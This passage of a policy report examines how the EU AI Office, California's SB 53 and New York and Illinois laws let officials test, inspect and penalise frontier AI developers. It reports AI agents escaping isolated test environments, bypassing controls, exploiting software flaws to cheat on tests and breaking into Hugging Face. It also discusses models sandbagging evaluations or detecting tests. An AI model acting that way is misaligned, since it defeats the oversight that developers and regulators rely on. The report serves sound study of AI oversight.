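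Before opening proceedings, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs an initial finding of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. CCIA Europe argues that this power is unlawful because EU law grants it for AI systems but not for models, and an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act. It also points out that the provider has no right to be heard first and that an order may be unworkable for open-source models. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The first company to receive an interim order will very likely take the question to the Court of Justice.

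The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, quoted the draft at length. Its article and the two sets of feedback together show how much the text changed.

| | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to everything that employees have | The same, but "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
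| Logging | Commission may have it disabled and removed | Commission may have it disabled |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Declaration required |
| Provider's say over experts | No formal right to object | May send reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By a formal decision |
| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | Unchanged |
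| Publication of test results | No rule | No rule |
| Length of an evaluation | Commission decides | Commission decides |

Industry won most of the procedural changes it sought, but not the minimum of four weeks to reply that CCIA Europe had requested. The access powers barely changed. Uuk got the declarations of interest, but not his proposals for testing periods that match a model's complexity and risk, published summaries of the results, or confidentiality for businesses that complain about their own supplier. He also pointed out that the draft mentioned periodic penalty payments without any rule on when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final text has the same gap, so a provider that refuses access to its model or stalls on a request for information risks only a single fine.

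### Inspections cover AI products, not the models inside them

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI also gave the AI Office powers to inspect companies. *Article 75a* (Future of Life Institute) lets officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or files while they work. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not ask whether it is needed. The member states strengthened these powers during the negotiations, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares them to those in competition law, which the Commission uses to raid suspected cartels.

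The Commission can test an AI model but cannot send inspectors to a company because of one, despite the title of The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 75a applies to the AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1), and it allows inspections for tasks "under this Section", meaning Section 3 of the chapter. The rules on models, including Articles 91 and 92, are in Section 5. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, confirms this reading, since it places models under Article 88 and systems under Article 75 and discusses inspections only for systems.

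In practice this distinction is less clear. The systems that the Office supervises include chatbots that run on their maker's own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Inspectors who visit OpenAI about ChatGPT may examine any material relevant to their task, which could easily include safety tests of the underlying model. Article 75a restricts the use of what they find to "the purpose of this Regulation", but that regulation is the whole AI Act, so the Commission could argue that it may use the same evidence in a case about the model.

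A company would object if the chatbot were only a pretext, and it would have some grounds. The Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the purpose must concern the product. Few product duties could provide such a purpose at the moment, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That leaves mainly the bans on certain harmful practices and the duties to label AI-generated content. Many high-risk products are outside the Office's control in any case. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that include systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

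Officials may also enter only premises in the EU, while the engineers who train and test the leading American models mostly work in the United States. The Office can carry out remote inspections and examine data "irrespective of the medium", but it is unclear whether an official in a company's Dublin office may insist on access to a server in California. The power is therefore strongest against Mistral, a French company and one of the few European developers.

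### The people available

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Soares, citing a Commission official, puts the AI safety team at 38. These are almost certainly the same team, and the small difference could come from the date of the count. Separately, the Commission proposed adding another 38 posts to the AI Office, but these depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

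McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the 38 additional staff would now begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, whose account is more exact, the extra staff were only a budget request when enforcement began.

Even if the Commission filled all 38 posts and assigned all the new staff to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, up from 72. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for general-purpose models alone, and the compliance team must also supervise AI products. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Omnibus's preamble calls for "adequate human, financial and technical resources" and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Omnibus leaves the amount to the normal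 budget process.

The Omnibus lets the Office recover the full cost of its supervision from a company whose AI product breaks the rules. Article 92 has no equivalent for models, so the Commission has to pay for its own tests. These can be expensive, because running a frontier model through long agent tasks takes a lot of computing power.

The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and his work will include model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can also draw on the 60 members of the scientific panel. Lawfare warns, however, that outside experts qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

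How serious the shortage is depends on what the Office tries to do. With 38 people, it can't test every model of the 30 or more companies that received its requests. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. It could probably complete two or three thorough evaluations a year if the companies cooperate.

### The months of talks over Mythos

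In the first half of 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to several frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. It also reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, after the Commission had asked for months. The Commission has since promised a blueprint for structured access as part of its action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

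The Commission could only ask at that point, because Article 92 did not become enforceable until August. Today it could set a deadline and threaten a fine, which would strengthen its position in a similar dispute but might not end it. An agreement to share a model can mean anything from providing an ordinary API account to handing over the weights, and the two sides could argue for weeks about which is "appropriate to the objectives". A company could also argue that a model it has not put on the EU market falls outside the Act, as lawyers already do about the agents that escaped during testing. As a last resort, the company could keep the model out of Europe, though it would lose a large market.

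The Commission does not need permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. But if it finds a serious danger and orders the provider to withdraw a model, copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

### What a test can find and what it would miss

A company can answer the Commission's questions truthfully and still mislead it about a model's abilities if the model sandbagged, meaning it deliberately performed worse on a test than it could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and, as Uuk recounts, warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. A developer whose tests have the same weakness could honestly report a score that is too low, and a request for documents would not expose the error. Evaluators with access to the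 model's weights have more ways to look for sandbagging. They can retrain the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or examine its reasoning for signs that it held back.

Tests can also check a company's claims about its safeguards. If a provider tells the Commission that its filters stop nearly all attempts to get help with a cyberattack, an evaluator can make several thousand attempts and count how many succeed. Claims about monitoring are harder to test, partly because of the rule on logging. To learn whether a company notices a misbehaving agent, the evaluator has to leave the company's logs running, which lets the company see what the evaluator is doing. The Commission would probably have to run a secret test of the model and a separate, open test of the monitoring.

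The break-in at Hugging Face shows a limit of testing models. An evaluation might well have revealed that OpenAI's models could find unknown software flaws and would use them to cheat on a test, but evaluators would have had to examine OpenAI's test environment too to discover that it contained such a flaw. The Commission may ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but OpenAI could argue that this does not include its internal testing network.

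A test that finds a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than a test that finds none. Evaluators who get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be safe, they may have run out of time or ideas, or the model may have detected the test and behaved well only until it ended. Uuk notes that outside evaluators widely agree that longer access makes their work more thorough, so he wanted the regulation to provide for longer evaluations of the riskiest models. Test results also go out of date with the next version of the model.

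The AI Office seems aware of these limits. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. They could follow a model from training to release and see the company's monitoring and incident records. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* are fairly basic ones, such as how long evaluators should stay, who settles disputes about the scope of their work and when a provider may black out parts of their report. They suggest that the Office is still some way from a settled method.

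### No evaluation yet

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned evaluations among the Commission's options, Cornelißen reported. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has started one, and it says it has only sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules do not require it to announce evaluations, so it could be conducting one confidentially at another developer.

The Commission has good reason to wait until it has assessed the two companies' replies. If it finds them insufficient, it can test either company's models for compliance after consulting the Board. It could do so before or during the formal investigations it is reportedly preparing.

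## California's SB 53 and its penalty for misleading safety statements

SB 53 relies on what developers write about their own safety work, and on penalties for false statements. Unlike the Commission, California cannot order a developer to hand over a model for testing. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and by early December the state had not announced any penalties under it. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, he used California's older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

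### What developers must publish or file

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish two kinds of document on their websites and send two others to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Anyone |
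| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | State officials |

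If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that then apply, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could cover the topic of outside evaluators by stating a policy of rarely using them. But the company must "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes, so promises that used to be voluntary become legal duties.

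Smaller frontier developers publish far less than large ones. Their transparency reports include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which would hardly help an official judge whether the model is dangerous.

The summaries about internal use could have been especially valuable in 2026, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental. However, SB 53 requires companies to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not clearly require a new assessment each quarter, so a company that assessed the risk less often might have less to send.

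Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Nothing in SB 53 lets an official ask to see that full version. A subpoena could probably force a developer to produce it, though, and the five-year rule means it should still exist by then.

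### Two bans on false statements

The first ban applies to every frontier developer and covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models or its management of that risk. The second applies only when a large frontier developer makes such statements about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

Neither ban specifies an audience, so a false statement can break the law whether it appears in a system card (the technical document that companies publish with a new model), a podcast interview, a sales pitch or a letter to the Attorney General. Unlike Article 101 of the EU Act, SB 53 has no separate penalty for giving officials misleading answers, but a developer that gave the state a false account of its catastrophic-risk testing would probably break the first ban.

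The first ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, a much narrower subject than safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The ban therefore applies if a developer falsely claims that its model cannot explain how to make a nerve agent, but almost certainly not if it falsely claims that its coding agent never deletes customers' files. A claim that "our test environments are secure" is a less clear case, and a court would have to decide whether a reader would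 take it as a claim about catastrophic risk.

A court would probably reject a developer's argument that nothing it wrote could have been "about" a catastrophic risk because its model posed no foreseeable one. The sentence "our model poses no catastrophic risk" is plainly about catastrophic risk, and is the claim the legislature had most reason to worry about.

The second ban, on lying about whether a company followed its own framework, is easier to enforce because the state can compare the framework with the company's records. To show that a company lied about catastrophic risk, the state has to establish what the risk was, which may take months of expert testimony.

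### "Made in good faith" and reasonable

Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The burden of proof probably differs from that under the EU Act, where the Commission has to show that a provider was at least negligent. SB 53 does not assign the burden, and California courts usually place it on whoever relies on an exception. If they do so here, Bonta would have to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer would have to prove that it was made in good faith and was reasonable. That would help the state considerably, because the developer holds the emails and test logs.

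It is less clear whose good faith counts. Suppose a chief executive announces that a new model meets every requirement of the framework, because the head of safety told her so. The head of safety had relied on a dashboard where every box was green, but an engineer knew that one box turned green whether or not the safeguard was running. The chief executive was sincere, but a court could treat the engineer's knowledge as the company's own. It could also avoid that issue and ask whether a company acts reasonably when it announces full compliance without consulting the people who built the safeguard. A requirement of reasonableness therefore gives companies a reason to make sure that what engineers know reaches the people who write public statements.

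Courts also need a standard for deciding what is "reasonable". Common industry practice would be the obvious evidence, but in a young field every company may be testing badly in the same way. The statute has no equivalent of the EU Act's requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations, so a developer could defend a weak test by showing that its competitors used it too.

The exception applies only if the statement "was" reasonable, which suggests that it should be judged as of when the developer made it. A company that tested a model properly in March could then rely on the exception even if the claim on its website had become false by September. The state would reply that a company repeats a claim for as long as it leaves it on a page that customers read. The state's argument seems better the more the company knew about the change, since it could then hardly call the claim honest.

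### Who can be fined

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Some explainers still give the maximum as $10 million, which comes from an earlier draft of the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It applies when a developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a statement that breaks either ban, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework.

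Those penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but cannot be fined under it. This gap could matter for a start-up that has raised $2 billion and trained a very capable model but has sold almost nothing, because the $500 million threshold is based on revenue, not investment. The revenue is also measured over the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales took off in 2026 would first become "large" in 2027. A laboratory inside a big corporate group cannot use this gap, because its affiliates' revenue counts too.

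The state may have another way to reach the start-up. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs base a claim on the breach of another law. SB 53 states that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law. Bonta could therefore argue that a small developer's false statement was unlawful under SB 53 and seek a court order and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately spared small companies. If the false claim appeared in advertising, *Business and Professions Code section 17536* would also let district attorneys, county counsels and city attorneys seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's advertising law.

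A $1 million penalty is very small for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would risk 0.01% of that revenue on a single violation, compared with a cap of 3% in the EU. The total penalty depends on how courts count violations, which SB 53 does not explain. If a company makes the same false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, courts could count that as one violation or three.

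### A safeguard that never shipped

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework not to release any model with advanced hacking skills until a separate system is monitoring everything the model does. In May the company releases such a model without the monitoring system, which isn't ready. The company writes in the system card that the release "complied with our framework".

The Attorney General could allege three violations: that the company failed to comply with its framework, that it made a false statement about its compliance, and that its transparency report, which must summarize the steps taken to fulfill the framework, arguably did not comply with the law. The maximum penalty would be $3 million, or more if the company repeated the claim elsewhere.

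The good-faith exception applies to the bans on false statements but not to the duty to follow the framework. If a configuration error had switched the monitor off and everyone sincerely believed it was running, the company might escape liability for the sentence in the system card but still owe a penalty for failing to run the monitor. The state would not have to prove what anyone knew to establish that second violation, although a court would presumably set a lower penalty for an accident.

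The company could also have amended its framework before releasing the model. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the law would let the company delete the monitoring requirement on 1 May, release the model on 2 May and publish the amendment on 31 May. Until then, its website would show the old framework, and its claim of compliance would be true only of the new one, which outsiders could not see. The state would have a strong case that the claim was misleading.

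Third, the framework may be vague. If it requires monitoring for models with "advanced hacking skills and significant autonomy", the company can reply that its model had advanced hacking skills but not significant autonomy.

A dispute of this kind arose five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group, The Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework required extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

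Bonta has not announced any action over the release. If he sued, OpenAI would have a decent defense to the charge of making a false statement, because a company can honestly and reasonably hold one of two plausible readings of its framework. A charge that it had not followed the framework would depend on which reading the court preferred. OpenAI wrote the text, and judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but no court has decided whether that rule applies to a safety framework.

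The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI's own documents, without a subpoena or any access to the model. This is roughly how SB 53's drafters hoped the law would work, with outsiders doing checks that the state has few people to do. Such checks also give companies a reason to promise less, because a framework that commits a developer to "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to violate than one that names the monitor and the models it covers. The duty to publish a justification for every material change discourages companies from weakening an existing promise, but it does nothing about a framework that was vague from the start.

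### What disappeared after SB 1047

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening to oppose the state bill.

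| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 drafts, 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030, in one version | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for later violations | First unspecified, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Attorney General within 15 days | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
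| Statements about safety | Yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer | False statements banned, with no good-faith exception | False statements banned, with the exception |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $50 million for a model that cost $500 million in computing to train, but only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 punishes a false statement itself, whether or not it causes harm. An earlier version of SB 1047 also treated a lie in a developer's filings as perjury. Wiener removed that provision in August 2024, after companies and investors objected that it could send founders to prison.

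SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature in 2025. The earlier California Assembly analysis describes a version in which the Attorney General received the incident reports and could update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them. Late amendments, listed in the California Assembly analysis of September 2025, cut the maximum penalty by 90% and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The good-faith exception was a reasonable change, but the narrower incident reporting mattered most.

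### Why the law missed the summer's break-ins

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state took the view that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four branches:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
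- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so none of the first three branches applies. The third would have applied if someone had been injured.

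The fourth branch requires no injury, so it was the state's best chance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. That certainly counts as subverting controls, but it is less clear that the models used "deceptive techniques", because exploiting a software flaw does not necessarily deceive anyone. The branch also excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking but presumably not an escape, so the exclusion should not have protected it. The last condition, an increased risk of catastrophe, is a matter of judgment. Hundreds of agents that can leave a sealed environment and attack another company do seem to show such an increase,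 but a developer that had to decide within 15 days could have defended the opposite answer.

SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original draft. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

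In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027.

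### Subpoenas, and then a lawsuit

SB 53 gives officials no power to demand answers to follow-up questions. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, and a developer that learns more "may" amend its report. But if a report lacks detail, the office cannot require a fuller one under the act.

California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents and testimony on matters within their authority, even before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to order it to comply, and the court can hold it in contempt if it still refuses. A judge will generally enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is lawful, the request is clear and the material is relevant.

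This power is broader than Article 91 because it is not limited to compliance with an AI law, so OpenAI could not escape a subpoena merely by showing that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. It is also weaker, since the state has to go to court before an evasive reply can lead to a fine.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He used the subpoena to seek more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

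During the investigation, OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Without the investigation, more than 50 incidents would have stayed out of public view.

The state says it got little else. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations.

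Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. He may have concluded that a lawsuit would get him more information than a fight over the subpoena. During a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that withholds information.

The complaint's main claim is that OpenAI made misleading statements. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The alleged conduct resembles a violation of SB 53's bans, but the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Xinhua describes a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each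 defendant.

Bonta had several practical reasons to prefer the older laws. Under them, he does not have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned a catastrophe with more than 50 victims. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The state is also seeking restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. The smaller penalty may add up to a larger total, because courts can count each misleading communication separately, and 400 violations at $2,500 equal one maximum fine under SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

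OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

Attorney General Bonta also has authority over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its competitors, including Google, because he supervises charities and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he used this authority to obtain concessions, including a commitment to prioritize safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

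### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Elon Musk's company xAI has used it to challenge another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company argues that the law compels speech based on its content, so courts must apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. xAI also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that companies could raise similar arguments against other transparency laws, and that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

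In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit against it continues, writing that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country.

SB 53 is less open to a trade-secret challenge than AB 2013, because it lets developers redact trade secrets, but it may be more open to a compelled-speech challenge. US courts have long allowed the government to require plain factual disclosures about a product, but an assessment of catastrophic risk contains much opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a state law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech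 and extremism. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to take a position on a contested subject.

California can fairly reply that the social media law required companies to give their views on other people's political speech, while SB 53 requires a company to say what tests it ran on its own product and what it will do about the results. A developer that thinks catastrophic risk is unrealistic can write a framework that reflects this view. The argument is strongest for test results and safeguards, and weaker for the requirement to define when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

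The bans on false statements raise a different problem because they restrict speech. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the state can easily defend punishing a misleading claim in a sales document. That rule does not cover a chief executive's essay about the future of humanity. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so the state cannot punish a statement just because it is false. SB 53 is easier to defend than that law because it requires the falsehood to be material and excuses honest, reasonable mistakes. Even so, Bonta would be wise to start with a false claim about a test or a safeguard and not to bring cases over predictions.

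### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Opponents of state AI laws argue that a developer sells the same model in all 50 states and can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules, and that the risks are matters of national security. SB 53's drafters partly addressed these objections. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of California's if the federal scheme is at least as strict, and the Department of Technology must take account of federal definitions. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government. Newsom responded to the concern about 50 different laws by offering SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

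The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suggested it might use its powers to preempt them. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that December, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The FCC's authority concerns communications such as telephone and broadcasting, so the agency would struggle to show that this authority covers a safety report on an AI model. The safety commitments the White House agreed with AI companies in the fall of 2026 are nonbinding, as Duball notes, and cannot displace a statute.

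Congress could override SB 53 at any time, and the act allows for that possibility. How much California lost would depend on the federal law's wording. A law that displaced only state rules written for AI developers would end SB 53's framework and reporting requirements and both bans on false statements, but it would leave the Unfair Competition Law in place, so Bonta's suit against OpenAI could continue.

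## New York, Illinois and the California bills that would add auditors

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's two bans on false statements almost word for word, along with the exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. New York added an office to oversee developers, Illinois added a yearly audit by outsiders, and both states allow a higher penalty for repeated violations. Both acts are law, but their main duties have not yet begun. California may soon go further than either state. On 7 December 2026, its legislators introduced two bills, which are still only proposals. AB 1 would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, and SB 27 would make developers report every month how they use their computing power.

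### Two laws on California's model

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers. The terms below come from the New York State Senate's published text (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The general starting date for the Illinois law comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

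| | New York (law) | Illinois (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 in general; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones, as in SB 53; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones, as in SB 53 |
| False statements | Same two bans and same exception as SB 53 | Same two bans and same exception as SB 53 |
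| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives filings | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; incident and audit reports also go to the Attorney General |
| What officials may demand | The filings in the act, plus further reports if the office makes a rule | The filings in the act, plus access to the audit report with redactions |
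| Who pays for supervision | Large developers, in shares | Large developers, in shares |
| Outside check on claims | None required | Yearly independent audit |

A company that publishes the same false claim for customers everywhere could break all three states' laws. It would risk $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the maximum rises to $3 million each in New York and Illinois but stays at $1 million in California, for a total of $7 million. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's defines when a violation counts as "subsequent". If a company publishes two false statements a week apart, the $3 million maximum might apply to the second one immediately, or only after a court has penalized the company for the first.

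The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million, but it also created the new office.

Illinois sets no later starting date for its bans on false statements, so they should apply from 2027, a year before the state requires anyone to have a framework. A developer could probably break the second ban during that first year by lying about the framework it had published for California, since the Illinois definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

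### New York's office can write new rules

The New York office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are more information after an incident and delivery of frameworks to the office, but the office may consider others.

Both states also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, under which OpenAI did not clearly have to report the Hugging Face break-in. California will need a new statute to close that gap, but New York's office could probably close it with a rule that developers must report every escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. A company that ignored such a rule would arguably have failed to send a required document, which carries the $1 million penalty. The company could reply that the legislature chose a narrow definition on purpose and that the office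 may not widen it, and a court might agree.

A rule of this kind applies to every developer and takes time to write, so it is poorly suited to investigating a recent event at one company. The act doesn't let the office send one developer a list of questions and fine it for a bad answer, as the Commission can under Article 91. Each large developer must name a contact person "responsible for receiving inquiries", but the act does not require that person to answer them. To compel an answer, officials in both states would need a subpoena under some other law, as in California.

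New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, offices, main owners and contact people. Developers must file a new statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which gives officials a register that SB 53 does not provide. The register will miss any company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold.

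Unlike the other penalties, the one for a false disclosure statement has no good-faith exception, and the office can impose it after a hearing without asking the Attorney General to sue. It is only $1,000 for each day that the company leaves the error uncorrected, or $365,000 over a full year, but officials will find it far easier to impose than a $1 million penalty that requires a lawsuit. Unfortunately, it covers only corporate details and not the safety filings.

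The framework requirements differ slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the New York and California requirements as identical, but if a company publishes a page of generalities, New York has a stronger case than the other two states that the document does not comply.

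### What the Illinois auditor will check

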